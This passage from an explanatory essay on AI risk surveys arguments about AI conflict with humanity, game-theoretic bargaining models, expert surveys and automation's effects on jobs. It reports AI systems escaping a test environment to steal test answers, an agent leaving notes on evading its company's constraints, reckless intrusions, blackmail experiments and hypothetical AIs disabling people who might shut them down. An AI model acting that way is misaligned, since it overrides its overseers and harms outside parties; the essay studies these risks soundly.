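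Russell illustrates his arguments with Midas, genies and an e-mail from an alien civilisation, to which humanity sends an out-of-office reply. He refers to "Dr. Evil" and "Bondian villains" when discussing misuse. He also describes shrinking into his seat while watching *Transcendence*, a 2014 film in which activists gun down an AI professor from Berkeley. He and Tegmark then used the Hollywood film as an occasion to make their case, in a review published with the physicists Stephen Hawking and Frank Wilczek. This imagery makes the arguments easy to group with the stories they are meant to correct, though it doesn't make them wrong. For example, the reviewer for AI and Faith explains the control problem by telling readers to remember HAL.

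### What they have said since 2025

In *The intelligence explosion*, Barrat (2025) moves much of the danger from an imaginary laboratory to products that people already use, and one chapter is called "Generative AI on trial". In his summary of the book, he complains that chatbots invent convincing academic references and that their designers cannot explain what happens inside them. He quotes Russell as saying that "we have absolutely no idea how it works". He also gives more space to human misuse of AI, such as surveillance by governments and possible cyberattacks by extremists. He grants that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing.

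The ending Barrat predicts has changed less. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *The Intelligence Explosion*, he thinks a superintelligence will likely take steps to destroy the human species. In his own summary, he writes more mildly that such a system "could" do catastrophic things if its goals do not match ours, and he asks for regulation, oversight and transparency. The Kirkus review of the book stresses that competition between technology companies drives the threat.

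Tegmark has become more pessimistic about what will happen if AI development continues as it is. In 2025 he and three colleagues studied how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones. He told *The Guardian* that companies should calculate the chance of losing control before they build a superintelligence, as physicists calculated the chance of igniting the atmosphere before the first nuclear test. His own figure was about 90 per cent, but it depends on a simplified model and assumes that people go ahead with methods like today's.

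In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark leads, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. Russell signed it and described it as a request for adequate safety measures, not a ban in the usual sense. In February 2026 Russell told the news agency AFP that governments were letting private companies play Russian roulette with every human being on Earth.

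Bostrom rejected that comparison the same year in his paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He wrote that building superintelligence is less like Russian roulette than like risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, which in this case is ordinary ageing. If people alive today have 40 years left on average, and a successful superintelligence would extend that to 1,400, then building it raises their average life expectancy as long as the chance of disaster is below about 97 per cent, since 3 per cent of 1,400 is 42.

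The calculation counts only people who are already alive. If the survival of future generations matters too, as Bostrom argued in much of his earlier work, a far smaller risk would justify waiting. Even when he counts only living people, he often favours moving quickly until superintelligence is within reach, then pausing briefly before using it fully. Bostrom, the philosopher most often credited with predicting doom, now argues that waiting too long could also cause deaths, while Russell and Tegmark want to stop until somebody can show that it is safe to continue.

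## Is conflict between humans and machines inevitable?

Bostrom, Barrat, Tegmark and Russell all allow that people could avoid conflict with machines, so calling it inevitable is a stronger claim than any of them makes. For conflict to be inevitable, machines would have to end up with goals that clash with ours, competition would have to stop people from choosing safer machines, and the two sides would have to fight when they could have struck a deal. Researchers have argued for each of these claims, but all three depend on conditions that people can affect.

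### Goals without a drive to dominate

In September 2019 the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, argued in Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* that people confuse intelligence with a wish for power. The two seem linked because our primate ancestors used intelligence to gain social rank. But Zador and LeCun wrote that intelligence no more produces a drive to dominate than horns do. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, and orangutans mostly live alone. AI systems did not go through natural selection, so they did not need to evolve a survival instinct. Zador and LeCun expected armies to use AI and many workers to lose their jobs to it, but they thought robots would remain under human command.

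LeCun posted the article on Facebook, where Russell replied with a simplified version of his coffee robot example. The robot's only reward comes from fetching coffee. A person nearby might switch it off, and the robot has a button that switches off the person. Russell said the robot will press the button however small the risk that the person will switch it off, without any hatred or survival instinct. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the exchange.

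He is right about that robot. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1 per cent chance that the person steps in. Leaving the button alone is then worth 0.99 and pressing it is worth 1, so the robot presses it. But if the designers subtract 0.02 for harming someone, pressing the button is worth 0.98 and the robot leaves the person alone. LeCun mainly replied that engineers would obviously include such a safeguard, as they put brakes in cars. He added that they could change the objective when problems appeared, and that a second machine built solely to stop the first would win. Zador pointed out that attacking people is risky because they retaliate.

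Zador and LeCun give good reasons to doubt that every intelligent machine will want power, but Russell gives good reasons to think that a machine without that wish could still be dangerous. They still disagree about whether engineers will foresee enough of what can go wrong, or be able to correct it afterwards. LeCun mentioned that Facebook had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell said that this proved his point, because a company had given the wrong objective to a system that reached billions of people. LeCun saw it as an unremarkable mistake that engineers had fixed. Both descriptions seem fair, but Facebook's software could not resist the correction, so the case is weak evidence about a system that could.

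Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who moderated the debate, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 per cent chance of solving the problem, while Russell would not accept the remaining risk. If he is right, they disagree partly about how much risk is acceptable.

One of LeCun's replies is now out of date. In 2019 he said that essentially no AI system was autonomous, because engineers trained each one in advance and it could not then depart from what it had learned. Companies now run agents that devise their own strategies over hours or days.

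*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* also raises a newer objection. It argues that a rational agent has no need to preserve its goals, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has it and so hasn't failed to pursue anything it now wants. The obvious reply is that an agent that wants paperclips can foresee, before it drops that goal, that doing so will lead to fewer paperclips. Even if the objection succeeds, it removes only goal preservation from Bostrom's list of instrumental goals, and an agent would still have reasons to survive and gather resources.

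### Selection without malice

Zador and LeCun's reassurance depends on AI not having evolved. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that it will. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection:

1. Individuals vary.
2. Later versions resemble earlier ones.
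3. Some variants spread faster than others.

Natural selection requires variation, inheritance and differences in how often variants are copied, none of which requires genes. AI agents can meet all three conditions because companies adapt them to different tasks, build new ones from old ones and copy whatever sells.

Hendrycks expects competition to favour the wrong traits. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, and a less responsible rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The rival's agent has more options, so it will generally do better, and other companies will imitate it. If such agents made up 1 per cent of the total and spread 10 per cent faster in each generation, they would be the majority after 49 generations. For humans, 49 generations take more than a thousand years, but software generations can be very short.

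By "selfish", Hendrycks means behaviour that helps a thing spread at the expense of others, whatever its intentions. He gives the example of the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat them both. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which repeats the argument, counts an AI that leaves people jobless as selfish even if it does not know what a human is. This definition makes the conclusion easier to reach but less alarming, because it also covers things nobody would call a war, such as a cash machine replacing a bank clerk.

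Lewontin's conditions also do not determine which traits will spread. As with Butler's argument, one objection is that people can select for obedience, and one of Hendrycks's examples supports it. Users abandoned the web browser Internet Explorer partly because it was slow and insecure, so competition eliminated the more dangerous product. His best answer is that buyers can select only for what they can see. An agent that only appears useful may sell as well as one that is useful, and a capable agent might learn to maintain that appearance. Competition is therefore more likely to favour safety where inspectors can detect a fault and courts make the seller pay for it. In the example above, a fine large enough to cancel the 10 per cent advantage would stop the less scrupulous agents from taking over.

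Hendrycks calls his own story of a takeover speculative and "far from certain". He says unprecedented global coordination could end the competition that drives selection, and he proposes better design and regulation in the meantime. He also expects many AI systems to improve gradually, and doubts that a single one will suddenly seize control. His argument gives good reason to expect pressure towards less controllable machines, but that pressure seems more likely to lead to a slow loss of human influence than to a war.

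### A prisoner's dilemma with machines

Even if some machines have goals that clash with ours, they might not fight us. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) analyses the choice of whether to fight as a game between two players, "humans" and "AIs". Under current law, an AI system is its owner's property. A company that finds its system pursuing the wrong goals will want to retrain it or switch it off, and the police and government will side with the company. The system then has a reason to strike first, as Russell's coffee robot does.

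Each player can attack or ignore the other. An attack is any attempt to disable the opponent permanently, and for humans this includes retraining or shutting down an AI system, which software companies do routinely. Salib and Goldstein give these illustrative payoffs:

| | Humans attack | Humans ignore the AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| **AI ignores humans** | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

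If humans attack, the AI gets a payoff of 1,000 by attacking too and 0 by not attacking. If humans leave it alone, it gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by not attacking, so it does better by attacking in both cases. Humans face the same choice, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither had attacked. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

The result depends on the order of the payoffs. If war were more destructive and a lone attacker got only 2,500, each side would do best to leave a peaceful opponent alone, and would attack only if it expected an attack. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that such a game is possible. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest kind of game to escape, so their model is better read as a test of remedies for conflict than as a forecast.

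A legal right not to be deleted is a weak remedy. Humans would still make the AI work for them, but would have to leave it better off than before. With the payoffs in the table, they could give the AI 1,500 of their 5,000 for obeying. That is more than the 1,000 it gets from mutual war, and the 3,500 humans keep is more than the 3,000 they get from leaving it alone. But if a successful attack is worth only 3,999, no division would satisfy both sides, because together they need more than 4,000. The AI would also have reason to doubt that humans would honour the right once it became burdensome.

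Salib and Goldstein therefore propose letting AI systems own property, make contracts and sue, as companies can. Trade creates value, whereas a right not to be deleted only moves it from one side to the other. Suppose that trade earns each side an extra 500 a year on top of the 3,000, and that an attack would end it. After four years, each side would have gained 5,000 from peace, as much as from a surprise attack, and it would gain more every year after that. The proposal works only if people have something that machines would buy. Salib and Goldstein argue that people might for a long time, since even a machine that is better at everything could gain by leaving some tasks to people and spending its own time on more valuable ones.

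One risk of the proposal is that machines could use their property to gain influence. But the game's payoffs depend partly on laws, which people can change.

### Bargaining in place of war

Most disputes between states never become wars, because fighting destroys some of what the two sides are fighting over. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) illustrates this with two states that dispute $100. Either can start a war that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is therefore worth $30 on average to each state, and both would prefer any split that gives each more than $30. Fearon tries to explain why rational opponents ever fail to agree on such a split.

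Goldstein (2025) applies this reasoning to machines in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*. Suppose humans and an AI are dividing all the value of the long-run future, which totals 1. The AI would win a war with probability *p*, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. War is then worth *p* − 0.1 to the AI and (1 − *p*) − 0.1 to humans, so both sides prefer peace if the AI's share is between *p* − 0.1 and *p* + 0.1.

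| | AI's chance of winning | Value of war to AI | Value of war to humans | AI's share in a deal that both prefer to war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.4 |
| Later | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.7 to 0.9 |

If the AI's chance of winning stayed at 0.3, the two sides would have plenty of room to agree. But if both know it will rise to 0.8, humans can expect to keep at most 0.3 later, while fighting now is worth 0.6 to them.

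A permanent split of 0.65 for humans and 0.35 for the AI would be better for both than war today. But once the AI was stronger, it could get 0.7 by fighting, so it would have a reason to demand new terms. Humans can foresee this, so peace requires a promise they can trust that the AI will keep to the original split.

Humans could accept peace without such a promise if enough of the value came before the shift in power. Even if the AI let them have everything before the shift and 0.3 afterwards, the early period would have to contain about 43 per cent of all the value at stake to match the 0.6 from war. If the future is long and the AI improves within a few years, the early period will contain far less.

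In this example humans start the war, whereas in films the machine usually attacks first. Fearon stresses that the weakening side fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, not necessarily a later attack. He also points out that a rising power can avoid a war by limiting its own growth. For AI, this would mean a verifiable cap on how quickly systems improve, which Goldstein recommends.

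Goldstein gives two more reasons why a deal might fail. First, the sides may disagree about who would win. If the AI puts its chance at 0.6 and humans put theirs at 0.7, the AI will demand at least 0.5 of what is at stake and humans at least 0.6, which together exceed the total. Such disagreement is likely because test scores do not show how well an AI would fight, and because some people will assume that a machine could never win. Second, a war might be hard to limit. Human enemies can agree to spare each other's cities or civilians, but an AI may have neither, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Goldstein suggests giving AI systems a territory of their own, perhaps Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to respect.

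Goldstein concludes that there is a significant chance of war, but not that war is inevitable. His model assumes that AI systems have goals of their own and can act together, which is far from established. The model also does not apply to machines vastly stronger than people, a case he compares to humans stepping on anthills. If an AI had a 99 per cent chance of winning, and war would reduce its gains by only 0.1 per cent of the total at stake, it would have no reason to leave humans more than 1.1 per cent. A deal would still be possible, but people would have to live on that share or rely on the machine's goodwill.

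### The case for near-certainty and the case against

The strongest current argument that humanity would lose everything concerns machines of this kind. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue roughly as follows:

1. Engineers grow modern AI systems by adjusting billions of numbers until the results improve. They do not write the goals in, and they cannot yet read them off afterwards.
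2. Training produces preferences that only loosely match what it rewarded. Evolution rewarded our ancestors for finding energy-rich food, and their descendants invented sweeteners with no calories.
3. A superintelligence with such preferences would have better uses for the Earth's resources than keeping people alive.
4. It would win. Nobody can say how, but a beginner can be sure of losing to a chess program without being able to predict its moves.
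5. People would get no second attempt, because a serious mistake with a system that can kill everyone is also the last one.

The fifth step is a reply to LeCun's point that engineers correct objectives when problems appear, and it is hard to dismiss if the fourth step is right. The second step seems the weakest. The example of sweeteners shows that training can miss its target, but not that it will miss by a fatal margin. Evolution also favored loving one's children, and most people still do. Engineers, unlike evolution, can examine a system and retrain it many times before it becomes dangerous, although Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that success with weak systems will carry over to strong ones.

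Like MIRI's other warnings, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* makes a conditional prediction about what would follow from building a superintelligence with anything like today's methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote the book to stop anyone from doing so.

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors published in April 2025, makes the choice more explicit by having two endings. In both, a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own research, and its staff find evidence that the company's best system is pursuing goals of its own. A small committee must decide what to do while a Chinese rival catches up. In one ending, the committee continues. Later systems win the public's trust, then strike a bargain with their Chinese counterpart rather than with people, who by then have nothing the machines need, and kill humanity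 with biological weapons. In the other ending, the committee slows down, and researchers replace the system with ones whose reasoning they can follow. Humanity survives, though a few people hold enormous power.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the assumptions behind both endings. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do so because factories and habits had to change too. They argue that people can control AI systems by limiting access, monitoring what the systems do and installing fail-safes, even if the systems' goals are imperfect. They also doubt the paperclip story, since a system that took orders so literally would fail at ordinary jobs long before anyone trusted it with power.

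That last objection misses part of Bostrom's argument, in which the machine understands what people meant but pursues something else. Narayanan and Kapoor are more convincing about ordinary safeguards, which could contain a faulty system whatever caused the fault. But somebody has to install and maintain those safeguards, which is difficult while competitors hurry ahead.

In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan updated this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research, but they do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They still think AI's effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what the machines can do, and they call society's resilience the most neglected defence. They are now closer to the alarmed side on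 capabilities, but still disagree with it about whether institutions will have time to respond.

### What surveys of experts show

Surveys support neither certainty of disaster nor certainty of safety. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences, and a journal published the results in October 2025. In one question, they asked for the chance that people would fail to control future AI, causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The average answer, which Salib and Goldstein quote, was about 19 per cent. The median was 10 per cent, so a minority of researchers with high estimates raised the average.

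Other participants answered a broader question about AI causing the same outcome in any way, and their median was only 5 per cent. A broad risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so either the wording affected the answers or the two groups differed by chance. In both cases, the figures are better treated as a sign of concern than as measurements of the risk.

Forecasters with good track records have been less worried. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent among AI specialists and 0.38 per cent among generalist "superforecasters". Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) and found that only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence. The least concerned tended to know the least about such arguments.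 Learning the arguments may make people more worried, or worried people may be more likely to look them up.

None of these surveys asked about a war with machines, and all of them took place before the events of 2026.

### "Skynet Day" and other incidents

In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, with the usual safeguards removed. Kahn and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out*, report that the models correctly guessed that Hugging Face held the answers to the test, and went to get them. According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, which cites Reuters, the escape began on 9 July and the attack followed on 11 July. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July. Kellman and Bahr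 (2026), in *James Cameron tried to warn us*, say that "Skynet Day" became shorthand for 22 July, when the news was spreading.

The intrusion fits the books' argument well. OpenAI described the models as "hyperfocused" on solving the test and willing to go to extreme lengths for a narrow goal. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. They sought access to its computers because that helped with the task, a small-scale example of instrumental convergence. In Scientific American's *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, Philip Torr, an engineer at Oxford, says the model "wasn't malicious" and calls the incident an example of misspecified goals. The intrusion also weakens LeCun's claim that only ridiculously stupid designers would omit the necessary safeguards, because OpenAI has capable engineers and its safeguards still failed.

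The resemblance to Skynet is much weaker, because Skynet sets out to exterminate people and these models cheated on a test. OpenAI said that all the evidence pointed to a fixation on the test, and the published accounts mention no attempt to hurt anyone. Hugging Face used AI to help contain the attack, and had done so by the time OpenAI contacted it. Kahn and Forlini report that it had to use a Chinese model because the safeguards on a leading American one interfered with its defence.

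An AI agent may have made plans to evade its restrictions. Platformer quotes a Reuters report that an OpenAI agent left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on how to get free of the company's constraints. Reuters could not establish whether this was connected to the Hugging Face attack. If the report is right, leaving these notes was closer to planning than cheating in a test is. But the agent might have left them because the constraints interfered with its work, and getting around a company's controls is very different from planning to attack people.

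Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Its September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, says that testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but that a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

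Anthropic was assessing its own products, so outside investigators should check its conclusions. It is also risky to generalise from security tests, in which models are assigned to break into systems, or from the staged experiments in which models have resorted to blackmail. But if Anthropic's account is accurate, what happened is closer to *WarGames*, in which a computer cannot tell a game from a real war, than to *The Terminator*.

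## Could people lose their work and their civilisation without a war?

The AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 did things nobody had asked them to do. Two older fears could come true even if machines always obeyed. Machines that did every job well could leave people without work, and a society that no longer needed people's work might slowly stop serving them.

### From the automatic factory to the chatbot

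In 1949 a large industrial company asked Norbert Wiener whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. He refused to help and instead warned the head of the American car workers' union in *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (Wiener, 1949). He described a factory where a cheap computer would take readings from photocells and thermometers, move the machinery and check the results. He expected this to lead to "the factory without employees" and guessed that unemployment would become critical in ten to twenty years, or perhaps only two if a war took workers away and machines filled their places.

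Wiener thought silence would achieve nothing, because other people would soon have the same idea. He offered to back the union whether it tried to suppress the machines or helped to make them and kept the profits for workers. He argued that anyone who competes with slaves, human or mechanical, must accept the conditions of slave labour. In an unpublished essay from the same year, which the journalist John Markoff quotes in an article reprinted by BeyondTHC, he wrote that the routine factory worker might become "not worth hiring at any price".

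Time magazine reported that people had dismissed Wiener as an alarmist, and it gave part of its article the heading "Frankenstein Monster?". According to *Norbert Wiener on automation and unemployment*, his approaches to the unions never led to the joint planning he wanted. He was partly right about job losses. From the 1960s, a first wave of automation eliminated the jobs of more than a million American factory workers, including 160,000 members of Reuther's union. But over longer periods, automation seems to have raised overall unemployment far less than he feared.

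Kurt Vonnegut's first novel, *Player Piano* (1952), dramatises the warning, and one of its characters credits Wiener by name. American managers have learned to run their factories without the workers who left to fight in another world war, much as Wiener predicted. Engineers once recorded a skilled machinist's movements on tape, and the tape now runs the lathes. People without work get houses, televisions and insurance, and can join the army or a public works corps, but they are miserable because nobody needs them. Paul Proteus, a factory manager, joins a revolt in which crowds wreck the machines. Soon afterwards, some of the rebels are happily mending a drinks machine. Vonnegut seems to say that an income is a poor substitute for being useful, and that people who smash machines may also enjoy making them work.

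In *Rise of the Robots* (2015), the software entrepreneur Martin Ford extended the fear from factories to offices. He argued that software could do much of the routine work of lawyers, journalists and other graduates. He also worried that companies would lose their customers. He retold an old story, which exists in several versions, in which Henry Ford II shows Reuther some new robots and asks how he will get them to pay union dues. Reuther asks how Ford will get them to buy cars. One company can replace its workers and sell to those of other companies, but if all companies do it, few customers have wages to spend. Martin Ford proposed a guaranteed basic income.

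Since 2025 the heads of AI companies have given the warning themselves. Dario Amodei predicted in May 2025 that AI could eliminate about half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*). He repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*. Sam Altman said customer support would be "totally gone", a forecast that Sellers (2026) questions in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) reports that both men have said demand for human labour will disappear as AI advances.

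### Tasks, prices and new work

A job usually consists of many tasks, and a machine may take over only some of them. Suppose 100 people answer 1,000 enquiries a day, and software takes over half the work on each enquiry. Fifty people can now do what 100 did. But the service has become cheaper, so the company cuts its price, and customers send 1,500 enquiries. That requires 75 people. The company also hires 15 people for new tasks, such as checking the software's answers, which brings the total to 90. In general,

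jobs = 100 × (1 − *a*) × *D* + *N*,

where *a* is the share of the old work that machines do, *D* is demand compared with before, and *N* is the number of new jobs.

| Share of old work done by machines | Demand | Old jobs left | New jobs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 50 per cent | 1.5 times | 75 | 15 | 90 |
| 50 per cent | 2 times | 100 | 15 | 115 |
| 90 per cent | 3 times | 30 | 15 | 45 |
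| All | Any | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Automation can therefore increase employment if customers respond strongly enough to lower prices. The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect in 1865, when more efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal. But the more of the work machines do, the more demand has to grow to keep the same number of people employed. If machines did 90 per cent of the work, demand would have to grow almost tenfold, and if they did all of it, no increase in demand would preserve jobs. Even the 15 new jobs in the last row exist only if machines cannot do those tasks too.

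*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who expects that if machines replaced all existing labour, entrepreneurs would create "dizzying arrays of new industries" and hire as many people and AI systems as they could. Past experience supports this so far, since most of the farm workers whom tractors replaced found other work, but tractors could not also do the jobs those workers moved into.

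While some tasks still need people, automation can raise wages because each remaining worker helps to produce more. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) includes a simple model in which the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks to nothing. Wages rise at first, then collapse before the last task is automated. If the model is roughly right, good wages today are a poor guide to wages after full automation.

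The most famous estimate in this debate does not account for demand or new tasks. In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford estimated in *The Future of Employment* that 47 per cent of American jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. They and a group of machine learning researchers first judged by hand whether 70 occupations could be automated. An algorithm then used these judgements, and data on the skills each job requires, to estimate the probability that computers could do each of 702 occupations. Frey and Osborne classed every job in an occupation that scored above 70 per cent as high risk.

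Frey and Osborne's 47 per cent was an estimate of how many jobs it would become technically possible to automate, though newspapers often reported it as a forecast of job losses. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn looked at the tasks individual workers do and judged only about 9 per cent of jobs in rich countries to be at high risk. More Americans had jobs ten years after the Oxford paper than when it appeared. The 47 per cent estimate is now mainly of historical interest, partly because the paper rated software developers and writers as fairly safe, and language models have since learned to do much of the work of both.

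### What has happened to jobs so far

Call centres are a good place to look for job losses because chatbots can do much of the work. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, reports that the number of call centre workers worldwide has fallen 5.3 per cent from its peak in December 2023. Employment fell from a year earlier in each of the last eight quarters, the only such falls in 70 quarters of data. In middle-income countries, other office work has kept growing. Only 10.8 per cent of the workers who move to other jobs reach better-paid roles such as technical support or software. Half go into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for lower pay.

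The decline is real, but the jobs are far from "totally gone", and some reports describe a boom. Outsource Accelerator's *AI boom is growing offshore call centers, not shrinking them* says that employment in the Philippine industry nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to 2 million, and suggests that AI is increasing demand, as cheaper steam power did for coal. But most of that period came before ChatGPT. The two reports are also compatible, because companies can move jobs from America to Manila while the world total falls.

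The most detailed evidence on young workers comes from the payroll company ADP. In their November 2025 paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen 16 per cent relative to less exposed occupations, while employment of experienced workers in the same occupations was stable. The losses were concentrated in occupations where AI replaces people's work and did not appear where it assists them. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) reports that the gap had widened to 19 per cent by August 2026. Part of the gap comes from growth in the least exposed occupations, where employment in this age group rose by about 10 per cent between November 2022 and June 2026. In the most exposed occupations, it fell by about 11 per cent over the same period.

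Economists at Google objected that higher interest rates were to blame, and others blamed overhiring by technology companies during the pandemic or the effects of remote work (Fortune, 2026). Brynjolfsson and colleagues had already tried to rule out several of these explanations. The pattern remained when they left out technology companies and jobs that people can do from home. They also allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm, but interest rates could still affect a firm's junior programmers more than its receptionists. AI seems likely to have caused part of the gap, but nobody has shown how much.

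A November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US estimates that America has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if growth had continued at its 2005 to 2019 rate. Irwin and Brown (2026) summarise the report in *1m+ missing jobs*. The estimate depends heavily on assuming that this growth would have lasted. White-collar jobs have actually fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million. The researchers say the missing workers "aren't being laid off" but were never hired. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3 to 8 per cent below its recent average. The researchers also name interest rates and the end of pandemic hiring as possible causes.

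Workers' share of national income is falling too. Pay and benefits made up 49.6 per cent of American gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (International Business Times, 2026) says 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929. Workers' total pay can still rise when their share falls. If total income grows from 100 to 110 while workers' share falls from 51 to 49.6 per cent, they receive 54.6, up from 51.

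On a different measure, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* also reports a record low. But the decline began long before chatbots, and GDN Online mentions weaker unions and globalisation among the causes. The think tank ITIF points to housing, because rental income grew by 92 per cent between early 2015 and early 2026, while wages and salaries grew by 68 per cent. The figures are consistent with Wiener's warning, but they don't show that AI is responsible.

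It may also be too early to see the full effect. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a *Fortune* article from December 2026, cites Census Bureau figures showing that only a quarter of American businesses use AI. So far, the evidence suggests that AI is making it harder for young people to start certain careers. It does not show a general loss of work, but there is little reason to expect one yet if most companies do not use the technology.

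### Decay under care

The unemployed in Player Piano still know how to run the factories, but the people in E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909) have lost that kind of knowledge. They live underground, each alone in a small room where the Machine supplies food, music and conversation at the press of a button. One of them, Vashti, lectures to an audience she never meets and dislikes being asked to visit her son Kuno in person. Kuno has climbed to the surface without permission and found that his muscles barely work. People begin to worship the Machine, though humans built it, and no one understands the whole of it any more.

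When the Machine starts to fail, the music crackles and the bath water smells. People complain to a committee, then get used to the faults. The repair equipment needs repair too. Finally the Machine stops, and the people who depend on it die. It never turned against them. Better maintenance could have saved them, but for generations nobody had needed to learn how to maintain the Machine.

The robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands" (1947) care for people more actively. An inventor called Sledge built them to stop people from destroying each other in war. They take over all work, then forbid anything that might hurt someone, including driving and most sports. Underhill, who used to sell simpler robots, watches his daughter give up the violin because the robots play better. If people are unhappy, the robots operate on their brains. Sledge tries to destroy the robots' central computer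 and fails. After the robots operate on Sledge too, Underhill assures them that he is happy, and sits with his hands folded because there is nothing left to do.

Forster's people could have stopped relying on the Machine at any time, but Williamson's robots would prevent people from giving them up. Williamson's robots are misaligned, and a better objective could fix that. A better objective would not necessarily help in Forster's world or in *WALL-E*, where people get more or less what they ask for.

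In *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell draws on Forster and *WALL-E* to describe what he calls enfeeblement. Civilisation survives because each generation teaches the next, and Russell estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years on this. They had to, because knowledge that nobody learned was lost or useless. If machines can run civilisation themselves, the practical reason to spend twenty years learning medicine or engineering disappears. Once enough people have stopped learning such skills, they may be unable to take back control even if the machines allow it. Russell thinks the remedy is mainly cultural, and that people would have to value ability and independence for their own sake.

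People still run marathons although cars are faster, and chess has thrived since computers became unbeatable, which gives some reason for optimism that people will keep skills machines have surpassed. But hobbies preserve only the skills that people enjoy, and there might be nobody who wants to learn how the sewage system works.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues describe how people could lose control by slowly handing influence over to machines, even if they stayed fit and well educated. They call this gradual disempowerment. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot function without people. This dependence is easy to overlook because it has always existed.

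Farmers, drivers and baristas supply coffee because they want wages, and their customers can buy it because they earn wages too. If machines do the work, people lose the wages they spend, and companies have less reason to produce what people want. A firm that insists on human supervision will also tend to lose to one that lets AI make faster decisions. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people might grow richer while controlling a shrinking part of the economy, or they might eventually be unable to afford land and energy because machines can use both more profitably.

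States have needed people as taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged governments to build schools and extend political rights. Suppose a government raises 80 of every 100 dollars of revenue from people's work, and neglecting schools would eventually cut their earnings by a quarter. Neglect would then cost the government 20 dollars. If AI companies come to supply nearly all the revenue and people's work supplies only 4 of every 100 dollars, the same neglect would cost 1 dollar, which may be less than the government saves on teachers. A government with automated forces would also no longer have to worry that soldiers and police might refuse to fire on a crowd.

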